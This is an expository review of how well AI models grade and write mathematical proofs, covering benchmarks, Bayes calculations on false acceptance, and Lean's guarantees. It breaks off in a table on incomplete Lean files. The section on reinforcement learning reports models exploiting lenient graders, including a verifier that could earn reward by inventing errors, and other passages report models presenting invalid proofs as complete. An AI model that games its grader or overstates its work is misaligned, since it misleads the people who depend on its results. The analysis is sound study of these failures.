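Ma and colleagues compared these options on ProofBench, a set of 145 contest problems with 435 solutions by o3, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. Experts scored the solutions on a scale of 0 to 7, with a mean of 2.38 and a median of 1. The choice of underlying model mattered most. Marking schemes helped every model, while reference solutions helped only some. The best grader, ProofGrader, gave o3 both a marking scheme and a reference solution and combined several runs. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.926 points on average.

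That average doesn't show how many invalid proofs the grader would accept. A grader that is one point off on nearly every solution can still be decent for ranking proofs. A dangerous grader that gives the exact score 87% of the time but confuses worthless proofs with perfect ones the other 13% would have about the same average error.

Ospanov and colleagues tested graders on their 48 altered solutions. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each difference in score by its square and is 1 for identical scores and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Their two human annotators reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. A majority vote of 16 judgments improved agreement by about 5% over a single judgment.

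Three of the four models examined most closely gave scores that were 1.4 to 2.2 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores were 0.6 points too low. These solutions are probably harder to grade than ordinary failures, because most of each text comes from a correct proof. Stronger models were also available by then.

The team's grader, MABGrader, has a model write an argument for each of the eight possible scores. The same model then judges how fair each argument is, focusing more on the scores that look promising. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with people from 0.46 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement stayed at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem.

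### Verdicts are easier than partial credit

Models do much better when they only have to decide whether a proof is valid. On 292 proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% with a majority vote of five judgments. Two people agree with each other about as often. Among the weakest graders, GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below the 64% that a program would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% were valid.

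Showing GPT-5 the reference solution changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points, whereas the graders tested by Ospanov's team mostly improved when they had both the reference solution and the marking scheme. The tasks differ, though. A grader needs the marking scheme to know how many points each part of a proof is worth, but not to judge whether a step follows from the previous one.

*RefGrader* found the same contrast with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts scored 90 of the model's own solutions from 1 to 4 and annotated the errors. The model reliably flagged the incorrect solutions when grading in a single pass, but it awarded partial credit poorly. It agreed better with the experts when it first derived a marking scheme for each problem from reference solutions.

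A single accuracy figure can still hide many false acceptances. ProofVerifier is a family of graders that Yang and colleagues trained on about 20,000 labeled proofs. On 238 test proofs, the largest version gave the right verdict 82.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model before training. The smallest version scored 76.8%. A breakdown by type shows how often it rejected invalid proofs:

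| Flaw | Share of the 97 invalid proofs | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Invented conclusion | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

These figures imply that the trained version rejected about 57% of the invalid proofs and accepted the other 43%. To reach 76.8% accuracy overall, it must have accepted about 90% of the valid ones. So it is a lenient grader, although its overall accuracy looks respectable. The researchers don't publish the same breakdown for the larger versions.

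### Finding the first error

A grader can reject an invalid proof by objecting to a sound step and missing the real error, so a stricter test requires it to name the first wrong step. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write proofs for 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory, and experts marked the first error in each invalid proof. When asked directly, GPT-5.4 identified the first wrong step, or recognized that the proof was valid, in 72.29% of cases. The FaithSieve system, built on the same model, did so in 81.43%.

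The system works in five stages:

1. It splits the proof into small transitions and records what is known and what remains to be shown before and after each one.
2. It rates how suspicious each transition looks, then selects the earliest suspicious one and a few before it.
3. It writes out what each selected transition claims, for example that a list of cases covers every possibility.
4. It translates the claim into Lean and scores how faithfully the translation preserves the meaning.
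5. It tries to prove the claim or its negation, and treats a failure to prove either as inconclusive.

For valid-or-invalid verdicts, accuracy rose from 88.29% to 93.71%, and wrong verdicts fell from 41 to 22. On 200 university-level proofs, exact accuracy rose from 75% to 84.5%. The small model Qwen3.5-9B benefited most on the olympiad set, rising from 53.71% to 74.00%, slightly better than GPT-5.4 without the system.

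When the researchers removed the system's split into small transitions, GPT-5.4's exact accuracy fell to 60.86%. When they relaxed the test for faithful translation, it fell to 70.86%, which is worse than asking GPT-5.4 directly. Evidently, a Lean proof of a slightly different claim can mislead a grader more than having no Lean proof.

GPT-4o is an old model, and its errors are probably easier to find than those of current models. The olympiad set also has no geometry or combinatorics problems, which are often harder to translate into Lean.

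Dividing the checking among specialized judges can also help when no formal tools are used. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single general-purpose judge agreed poorly with people on 80 annotated examples. Five specialized judges, one for the final answer and four for different aspects of the steps, reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

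### Writing out every step

People often discover an error in their own argument only when they write it out in full. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) applies this idea to grading. An AI agent tries to expand every step of a proof, listing what the step uses from the proof itself, which outside results it relies on and which trivial facts it needs. For each outside result, the agent must give a proof or a precise source and confirm that the result applies.

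The agent marks a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and then reconsiders whether the objection is a quibble. It leaves open any step it can neither justify nor refute. It accepts a proof only after verifying every step, and rejects the proof after five rounds without progress.

Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof's February problems, of which 11 were valid and 10 were not. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a grader also had to identify a faulty step. The numbers are averages over three runs, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent:

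| Method | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 8 | 7.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, writing out every step | 10 | 8 |

The last method is the only one that accepted no flawed proofs. Compared with reading one sentence at a time, it accepted only one fewer flawed proof and rejected one more valid proof. With no false acceptances in ten, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate still reaches 28%.

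The difference came from Aletheia's flawed argument about Euler characteristics, which all three simpler methods accepted. Writing out the step forces the agent to state the multiplication rule behind it and the rule's conditions, which exposes the problem.

The same strictness explains why the agent rejected some valid proofs. One concerned subgroups of a kind of group that specialists assume consists of matrices. The agent rejected the proof because the general definition does not guarantee this, but accepted it once it had the original conditions of the problem and a reference solution. A human referee from another field might well have raised the same objection.

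The proofs and the experts' comments had been online for months, so the models may have seen them. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof. But Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told only to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects it had learned from the published discussion. If so, GPT-5.4 might have benefited from it too, and a fair comparison of the methods would need new proofs.

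### What an acceptance is worth

A reader with an accepted proof wants to know how likely it is to be invalid, which depends on the author as well as the grader. Let v be the share of submitted proofs that are valid, a the share of valid proofs that the grader accepts, and b the share of invalid proofs that it accepts. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted proofs that are invalid is

(1 − v)b ÷ [va + (1 − v)b]

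Suppose a grader accepts 95% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 proofs by a weak author, 300 are valid. The grader accepts 285 of these and 70 of the 700 invalid ones, so about 20% of the 355 accepted proofs are invalid. A stronger author writes 700 valid proofs out of 1,000. The grader accepts 665 of these and 30 of the 300 invalid ones, so only about 4% of the accepted proofs are invalid.

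Rejections become less reliable as authors improve. About 2% of the weak author's rejected proofs are valid (15 of 645), compared with about 11% of the strong author's (35 of 305), so it makes more sense to have someone recheck the strong author's rejected proofs.

Both authors in the example produce valid proofs at realistic rates. About 30% of the Aletheia responses that people graded in the Erdős study were valid, and GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of First Proof's October problems. The grader in the example is fairly good. If the grader were instead the smallest version of ProofVerifier, which accepts about 90% of valid proofs and 43% of invalid ones, over half of the weak author's accepted proofs would be invalid, as would about 17% of the strong author's.

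The formula also shows why measured error rates become less certain as models improve. If a model's true error rate is 2% and graders misjudge 5% of both correct and flawed proofs, they will report an error rate of nearly 7%, and most of the proofs they mark as flawed will be correct.

### Why repeated checks help less than expected

An obvious remedy is to check each proof several times and accept it only if every check approves. If the checks make independent mistakes, two of them reduce the false acceptance rate from 10% to 1%. But some flaws may fool the grader every time. Suppose that this is true of 5% of invalid proofs, which is half of all the false acceptances in the example, and that the grader's other mistakes are random. For the weak author, the share of accepted proofs that are invalid would be:

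| Checks that must all approve | All mistakes independent | Half of false acceptances shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 12% |
| 10 | practically 0% | 16% |

Ten checks do worse than two in the last column because each extra check randomly rejects another 5% of the valid proofs but can't remove the flawed proofs that the grader always accepts.

The evidence suggests that graders share many of their mistakes. A majority vote of five GPT-5 judgments agreed with the human verdicts on 90.8% of the 292 proofs. If GPT-5's errors had been independent from one judgment to the next, agreement should have been about 95%, even if 5% of the human verdicts were wrong.

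Using different models helps, but they make some of the same mistakes. To label training data for ProofVerifier, Yang and colleagues collected five judgments of each proof from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept only proofs on which all five agreed. They sorted these into 30 groups by source, author model and prompt, and had people check samples. Twelve groups failed the check, and in the other 18 the unanimous verdict matched the human one 94.3% of the time on average. Some of the remaining 5.7% may be human errors, but unanimous agreement among models from three companies does not guarantee that a label is correct.

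The problem is worse when a model grades its own proof, because a false belief that led to a bad step can also make the step look right. *The Open Proof Corpus* compared four models as judges of their own and one another's proofs, and all except Qwen3 were least accurate on their own. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 84.8% to 87.8% of the other models' proofs. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from accepting flawed proofs.

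### Training a model to satisfy a grader

Developers also use graders in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many proofs, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds that scored well. If the grader wrongly rewards some kind of flawed proof, training makes that flaw more common, even if the model does not intend to deceive.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained in this way. The team had experts score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and trained a verifier to predict the scores. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors in it, so the team trained a second grader to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as estimated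 by this second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The team then used the verifier to train a proof writer. When they asked the writer to produce and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. So they changed the reward to

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its reasons)

A model that submits a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and gives good reasons, but nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. Unlike olympiad marking, this reward discourages overstating a proof's quality.

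As the writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. In the last two rounds, the team replaced human labels with automatic ones. The system analyzed each proof many times, and the second grader checked every reported error. If it confirmed none of them, the proof was labeled valid. The team says these labels matched expert judgment well but gives no figure. If the verifier always missed a proof's only flaw, the system would label the proof valid and add it to the next round's training data.

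Some of the reported improvements were measured with the same verifier used to train the proof-writing model, so they can't show whether the proofs became more valid or only more convincing to the verifier. The contest results are better evidence because experts read the proofs. For each problem, the system kept at least 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best until one passed every check or the system had completed 16 rounds. The experts judged 20 of 24 problems from three contests fully solved, including five of six from the 2025 IMO, and all 20 proofs had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model typically identified real faults in its own proofs. Training against this verifier evidently produced real mathematical ability.

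QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned first from proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then from a model grader that used marking schemes. *QED-Nano* (2026) reports that a human evaluator who read a sample of the model's proofs found no clear evidence that it had learned to exploit the grader, though the grader was occasionally slightly more generous than the evaluator. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a harness that merged candidate proofs and picked a winner through pairwise comparisons raised QED-Nano's score on IMO-ProofBench from 40.0% to 56.9%, but used about 22 times as much text.

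Training against a weak grader has also gone wrong in other fields. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task where a program could score every answer exactly. Training against the exact score raised the model's true performance from 0.731 to 0.871. When the model was trained against a grader that was too lenient, the grader's score reached 0.940 while true performance fell to 0.667. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers medical and science questions, a weak grader's scores rose sharply while a stronger panel's scores leveled off. A better grader narrowed this gap but did not close it.

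A grader's predictable mistakes seem to do more damage than its random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which a model found something that the grader always wrongly rewarded, and the model's real performance collapsed. Moderate random errors often did much less harm. Errors that survive repeated checking are predictable in this sense, so they are the ones a model is most likely to learn to exploit during training.

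A grader's false acceptance rate should therefore be measured on proofs that the trained model writes, because the rate on ordinary proofs may be a severe underestimate. If training raises the false acceptance rate from 10% to 50% in the example with the strong author, the share of accepted proofs that are invalid rises from about 4% to 18%, and this change could not be detected from the grader's own scores.

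## Whether models have internalized reliable deduction

Flawed graders would matter less if the models that write the proofs rarely made mistakes. The latest results make it tempting to conclude that models have internalized deduction, meaning that they reason validly on their own, with nothing outside them checking the steps. That could mean three different things, and different evidence would refute each:

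| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model makes few errors on new problems | Experts grade every proof it submits for a fresh, unselected set of problems, and the error rate exceeds a limit agreed in advance |
| Robustness | The error rate stays low when someone renames the symbols, rewords the problem or asks for a longer argument | The model fails clearly more often on equivalent versions of problems it can solve, or makes more errors per step in longer proofs |
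| Self-assessment | The model's verdict on its own proof tracks validity | Proofs that it endorses are hardly more likely to be valid than proofs that it doubts |

Longer proofs fail more often even if the error rate per step stays the same, because each added step is another chance for error. Robustness on longer arguments therefore has to be measured per step.

A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. Suppose a model writes 98 valid proofs out of 100 and endorses all 100. It is accurate, but its endorsements don't help a reader find the two invalid proofs. Another model might write only 30 valid proofs out of 100 and endorse exactly those 30. It is usually wrong, but its assessments of its own proofs are all correct, so a mathematician could safely rely on any proof it endorsed.

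### The argument from unpublished problems

The argument for internalized deduction is that models without a formal checker now write proofs of unpublished theorems that satisfy expert referees. On this argument, the models must be carrying out valid deductions themselves, because they cannot have memorized proofs that were never published.

GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten October problems without a harness, but it also submitted three proofs that failed. The result shows that the model can write valid research proofs, but not that it does so reliably.

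A model can't copy the proof of an unpublished theorem, but it may adapt the proof of a similar one. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems did best when the literature contained such a proof. Adapting a proof still requires some deduction, because the model has to work out which steps hold in the new setting. Close precedents also don't explain every success. On Problems 3, 5 and 9 of the June round, some systems found arguments that differed from the human proofs.

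The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. In a harness, some of the success comes from repeated checking and revision rather than from the model's own deductions. That objection doesn't apply to Astra's result, but Astra's failures raise a more serious one. A reasoner that took only valid steps would sometimes get stuck and return a partial result or nothing, but it would never present an invalid proof as complete. In the June round, half of the solutions that were not labeled incomplete failed, so the process that produced them does not consist only of valid deduction.

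A model that writes a correct research proof several pages long is almost certainly doing some deduction, because a process that ignored validity would have practically no chance of getting so many steps right.

### The argument from soundness

A deductive system is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The argument against internalized deduction is that a model that had internalized it would be sound, but models sometimes draw false conclusions from true premises.

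Davis and Marcus (2025), in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, compare the language models that failed the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two Google DeepMind systems that write symbolic proofs for a formal verifier. They argue that the DeepMind systems, unlike language models, cannot generate an incorrect proof, although they can fail to find one.

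Many of the known errors lie in a premise, so they are not clean examples of unsound deduction. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 99 as the answer to an olympiad problem after reasoning correctly from a false lemma about loops. The proof still fails, because a proof has to establish its lemmas, but the argument from soundness must rest on cases in which the premises are beyond dispute.

Pure logic provides such cases because it leaves no facts to misremember. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, by Konstantine Arkoudas and Serafim Batzoglou, describes ProofGrid, a set of logic tasks that a program can check. In one proof, GPT-5 derived the statement A8 from "A8 or not A6" and "not A6". This is like concluding that a match was cancelled from the premises "the match was cancelled or it did not rain" and "it did not rain". Both premises are also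 true if it stayed dry and the match went ahead.

### Mathematicians make errors too

Taken strictly, the argument from soundness would imply that mathematicians have not internalized reliable deduction either. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood pointed out a flaw in it 11 years later. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 that had a serious gap, which he repaired the following year with Richard Taylor. The usual explanation is that Kempe and Wiles had mastered the rules of deduction but made mistakes when applying them.

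This reply defeats the strict version of the argument, since one false step no longer shows that a reasoner lacks deductive ability. But if a defender can call every error a slip, no evidence could count against the claim that the reasoner has the ability. The claim becomes testable again only if the defender specifies how often slips occur, which makes it a claim about accuracy.

There seems to be no good estimate of the share of published theorems with invalid proofs, and published corrections give only a lower bound. Before the June round of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues had one expert referee each human solution for clarity and correctness, and they revised some of the solutions in response. They did not report how many revisions fixed a mathematical error, so this review gives no human error rate to compare with the 56% for the AI systems.

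A fair comparison would also have to use proofs at the same stage of review. A published human proof has usually passed the author's rereading, questions from colleagues and a referee's report, whereas graders usually see a model's proof before any outsider has read it. The closest human equivalent is a mathematician's first complete draft, and error rates for drafts are even harder to find.

Critics can reply that even if people and models might have similar error rates, their errors are distributed differently. Davis and Marcus quote the graders of the 2025 olympiad test, who observed that human contestants typically know whether they have solved a problem, whereas every model claimed success. Style may also be a better guide to quality in human work, because few people can write fluently about a specialty they don't understand, as models can. In their study of how reference material affects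 model graders, Ma and colleagues found that 80% of the 20 largest disagreements involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation but fundamental logical errors.

Suppose that 5 of 100 proofs are invalid and a journal has time to check only 20 thoroughly. If it checks the 20 that look weakest and four of the invalid proofs are among them, it misses one. If the invalid proofs look as good as the others, it misses four on average, so the same error rate does far more damage.

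Models may also repeat one another's mistakes more often than mathematicians do, as two systems with the same base model did in First Proof's June round.

This reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The remark about contestants is an impression rather than a measurement, and people also publish polished proofs that contain errors, as Kempe did. If the critics are right, readers should check model-written proofs more thoroughly than human proofs with the same error rate. But that would not show that models cannot deduce, because the location of the errors is weak evidence of how the model arrived at the valid steps.

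### Familiar theorems with an unfamiliar symbol

A reasoner that follows the rules of deduction should do equally well whatever symbols are used. Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025), in *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*, tested this with two textbook theorems of propositional logic. They asked for each proof twice, once with the usual arrow for "implies" and once with ♠ instead. The prompt supplied the axioms and one rule of inference, modus ponens, which permits the step from P and P ♠ Q to Q.

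One of the theorems states that P ♠ R follows from P ♠ Q and Q ♠ R. It has a short proof:

1. P ♠ Q (given)
2. Q ♠ R (given)
3. (Q ♠ R) ♠ (P ♠ (Q ♠ R)) (axiom)
4. P ♠ (Q ♠ R) (from 2 and 3)
5. (P ♠ (Q ♠ R)) ♠ ((P ♠ Q) ♠ (P ♠ R)) (axiom)
6. (P ♠ Q) ♠ (P ♠ R) (from 4 and 5)
7. P ♠ R (from 1 and 6)

Anyone can check these lines without knowing what ♠ means. A model that had learned only typical proofs about the arrow would have much less basis for checking them.

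The researchers collected three answers to each prompt from each of five models. One of the researchers, who has a master's degree in mathematics, compared the answers with a reference proof step by step. Claude 3 Opus did best. When the prompt contained only the axioms needed for the proof, its share of correct steps fell from 87% with the arrow to 72% with ♠. When the prompt listed all 14 axioms, the share fell from 67% to 33%.

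Models tended to write the right formula without a valid reason for it. In the hardest condition, 50% of the steps from Claude 3 Opus moved the proof in the right direction, but only 33% were correct. Dias-Alexiou and colleagues take this as a sign that models recall parts of the answer from memory.

The study is evidence that these models were not robust, but it does not establish whether current models are. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and the three small open ones got almost nothing right with either symbol. Each model gave only six answers per condition, and one person marked them. In some answers the model failed to recognize the character ♠, so part of the decline may come from misreading the prompt rather than from faulty reasoning.

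### Old problems in new settings

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) ran a much larger test in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, using 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. About three quarters of the problems ask for proofs. Four versions of each problem only rename the variables, for example with descriptive words, misleading words or random letters. A fifth version changes the mathematical setting but keeps the overall plan of the solution.

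One problem from 1938 concerns a buoy made partly of two cones. In one version, the variable for the buoy's volume has the misleading name "surfacearea". Another version has one cone instead of two and different rules for the painted area. The solver still has to express surface and volume in terms of the same two lengths, eliminate one of them, differentiate and find the best ratio.

Models graded the answers with the help of reference solutions, and a human audit of a 10% sample put their precision and recall above 97%. Four of the 18 models in the main test scored as follows:

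| Model | Original | Random letters | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% |

Renaming lowered these models' scores by about five points, and a new setting lowered them by 13 to 15. Hao and colleagues conclude that models' main remaining weakness is transferring a plan to a changed setting, and that stronger models have not overcome it.

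They also report that, across all the models, models given descriptive names failed 30% of the problems they had solved in the original version. But average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so almost as many problems must have gone from wrong to right. Most of the 30% is therefore probably ordinary variation between attempts. The corresponding figure for new settings is 57%, which is too high to explain this way.

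However, some of the new versions are harder. The original buoy problem has a best ratio of (2/5)√5, whereas the new one requires finding the root of a cubic equation. Hao and colleagues had another model compare the difficulty of each pair without seeing any scores. It judged 537 pairs equally difficult, and on those, average accuracy fell only from 21.5% to 18.1%. That is still a relative drop of about a sixth, but much of the overall drop seems to come from harder problems rather than from a failure to transfer the plan.

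A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did no better at transferring plans. On a sample of 100 problems, its accuracy fell from 57% to 33% in new settings, though only 76 of the pairs had usable answers and the sample had no control for difficulty. Renaming with random letters reduced its accuracy from 59% to 47%. That decline, the largest in four renaming tests, is statistically significant on its own but would not be after a standard correction for multiple tests.

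Golikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Hao and colleagues, altered the text of contest problems in 13 ways and found frontier models largely resilient. The problems have numerical answers, so the study does not test proofs. Strong models seem to have little trouble with unfamiliar names but may have real trouble with an unfamiliar setting.

### Machine-checked reasoning in ProofGrid

In ProofGrid's writing tasks, Arkoudas and Batzoglou give a model premises and a conclusion in propositional logic, and the model has to prove the conclusion in a small formal language that the prompt explains. Theorems from the literature don't help, and the result doesn't need a human or model grader.

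The best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each proved 99% of 400 easy problems. These scores come from a lenient checker that repairs small slips, such as a missing bracket or a confusion of the left and right halves of a statement, and rejects only serious errors. With a strict checker, scores fell by 19 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to 60%. In one proof, it explained a correct strategy in English but failed at an early line because it grouped "A and B and C" differently than the prompt specified.

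Arkoudas and Batzoglou infer that models have a largely sound grasp of deductive reasoning but are poor at executing it in precise notation. They acknowledge a less charitable reading of the same slips. The language takes only a few pages to describe, the prompt includes examples, and failing to follow a handful of clearly stated rules is arguably itself a failure of reasoning.

Notation is much less of an obstacle in a set of 300 harder problems. The model can write that a statement follows from up to five earlier ones, without naming a rule, and a program checks whether it does. This is close to how mathematicians write prose proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 72% of these problems, GPT-5.2 53% and Claude Opus 4.5 44%. The small model o4-mini solved 6%, despite a reported 99.5% on the AIME, a contest that requires only numerical answers.

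The type of problem mattered more than its size. The best models did well on some of the largest problems, where each result leads to the next. They did worst on problems with a hidden counting argument. For example, a set of statements might imply that several pigeons must fit into too few holes, with each statement mentioning only one or two pigeons. A solver can find the contradiction only by combining all the statements. On one family of counting problems, no model reached 40%.

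Arkoudas and Batzoglou also estimated how often a line of a proof contains a logical error. Their figures, which they call conservative, include 0.9% for GPT-5.2, 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.0% for GPT-5. At those rates, if errors were independent, a 50-line proof would contain no errors about 63%, 28% and 13% of the time, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more proofs than GPT-5.2 even though it made almost three times as many errors per line. Either its proofs were shorter or its errors were concentrated in a few of them.

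When models checked proofs instead of writing them, the 12 best did about as well on long proofs as on short ones, up to a few hundred steps. This supports one part of the robustness claim, but only for proofs whose steps are small and explicit. ProofGrid covers a tiny part of mathematics, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether a model recognizes its own bad steps

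ProofGrid also includes a test of self-assessment. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took each step from a model's own proofs and asked the same model, separately, whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Models often rejected steps that they had written themselves. If r is the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one such step, its stability score is

1 − log(1 + 5r) ÷ log 6

A model scores 1 if it never contradicts itself and about 0.61 if it later rejects a step in 20% of its proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe this instability as severe in every leading model, though GPT-5.2 was the most stable.

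This finding indicates that a model would not necessarily defend a step in its own proof if asked, so the confident tone of the text is weak evidence that the step is correct. But the model can detect many of its errors when it checks one step at a time. That fits the success of step-by-step grading and suggests that some bad steps are slips rather than fixed misconceptions.

Spotting an error in a full proof is harder, and false alarms are common. In another ProofGrid task, models judged 300 proofs generated by an automated theorem prover, 53 of which had a deliberately inserted error. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected all 53 but located the error in only 88% of them. GPT-5.2 approved about 5 of the 53 and rejected about 30 of the 247 sound proofs. About 2% of the proofs it approved were therefore flawed, while nearly 40% of the proofs it rejected were sound, so a checker this cautious is useful when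 there are enough proofs that some sound ones can be discarded.

Most of the model judges in The Open Proof Corpus were less accurate when judging their own proofs than when judging others. The wording of a request can also keep a model from noticing an error it could otherwise catch, as Petrov and colleagues found when they asked GPT-5 to prove false versions of theorems it could prove. On a ProofGrid task in which models fill in missing steps in algebraic derivations, many models were badly overconfident, so it would not be safe to accept, for example, every answer given with more than 90% confidence.

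Davis and Marcus think getting models to say "I give up" when they can't solve a problem matters more than getting them to solve more olympiad problems. They describe how an AI researcher, Lucas Nestler, accused the olympiad graders of faking their results and posted a proof by o3 as evidence, without noticing that the proof was invalid. When the economist Kevin Bryan suggested that better prompts would help, Davis and Marcus replied that success with such prompts would be evidence of mathematical ability but also of poor judgment, since human contestants don't need to be told to think carefully.

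This complaint dates from 2025, when the models in the olympiad test never reported failure. Some systems now do, including Anthropic's harness Siege. The complaint still applies, though less strongly, because two of the five proofs that Siege chose to submit in October were wrong.

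## What formal checkers guarantee and what they leave open

A formal checker accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules, whereas human readers and model graders can accept a bad step because it looks right. The main checker in recent AI mathematics is Lean, a proof assistant whose development began in 2013. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and theorems.

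### How Lean checks a proof

Take the claim that n ≤ n² for every natural number n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A hasty writer might argue that n is at least 1, so multiplying both sides of 1 ≤ n by n gives n ≤ n². This omits n = 0. A complete proof in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem le_square (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := by
  cases n with
  | zero   => exact Nat.zero_le _
  | succ k => exact Nat.le_mul_of_pos_right (k + 1) (Nat.succ_pos k)
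```

The first line gives the statement, and the rest is the proof. One case covers 0, and the other covers every number of the form k + 1. Each case cites a fact from Lean's library. Lean processes the file as follows:

1. It expands the statement into a precise formula, using the library's definitions of natural numbers, multiplication and ≤.
2. It runs the commands after `by`, called tactics. These build a proof term, which is the whole proof written out in Lean's basic language.
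3. It passes the proof term to the kernel, a small program that checks every inference against a fixed set of rules.
4. On request, it lists the axioms (unproved assumptions) that the theorem depends on.

In Lean, a proof that something holds for all n is a function that takes any n and returns a proof for that n. Lean checks the proof by checking that the function always returns such a proof, much as an ordinary programming language checks that a function meant to return a number doesn't return text.

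If someone deletes the `zero` line, Lean stops with an error, because case analysis on a natural number requires both a proof for 0 and a proof for k + 1, and the tactics cannot build a complete proof term without both. Asserting that n is at least 1 doesn't help, because Lean requires a proof of that too, and there is none for n = 0. De Moura (2025), Lean's creator, similarly introduces the language with a correct proof of a simple theorem and an incorrect one.

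The tactics can be complicated, and a language model may have written the whole file, but neither has to be reliable because the kernel rejects any faulty proof term. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms that few mathematicians would object to: equivalent statements are equal, one can pick an element from any nonempty collection, and elements that a relation groups together become equal in the resulting collection of groups.

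The kernel could have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. The same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

When a formal checker accepts a proof, it guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the listed axioms and the definitions it uses, provided the kernel works correctly. It doesn't guarantee that the statement's meaning matches its title, or that a prose proof published with it is valid.

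### How a wrong definition makes a theorem trivial

The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, like 11 and 13. Someone formalizing it might first define when two numbers are close:

```
def Close (p q : Nat) : Prop := p - q ≤ 2
```

The theorem could then be that for every N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, that are close. Because the natural numbers include no negative numbers, Lean sets 7 − 1009 equal to 0, so any two primes are "close" if the smaller one comes first. The theorem then follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean will accept a short proof of it. The statement looks right because primes above 2 are odd, so two different ones cannot be only 1 apart. Replacing the condition with q = p + 2 restores the intended meaning.

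Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example in which the defined object does not exist. A text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The text then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A translation into Lean can define n using a standard operation that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. This makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the claim without any sign that the original definition is meaningless.

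They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every definition of this kind, whether the object exists, even if the algorithm could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). They conclude that faithful automatic translation is harder than any computational problem. The result rules out a perfect translator, human or automatic, but it concerns the worst possible cases and doesn't show how often a good system would mistranslate an ordinary paper.

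### Files that only appear complete

A Lean file can compile and still fail to prove the advertised theorem, even if nobody intended to cheat.

| In the file | Why it compiles | How an audit catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` | It stands in for any missing proof, and Lean only gives a warning | List the axioms |
| An added axiom | The author assumes the hard step outright | List the axioms |
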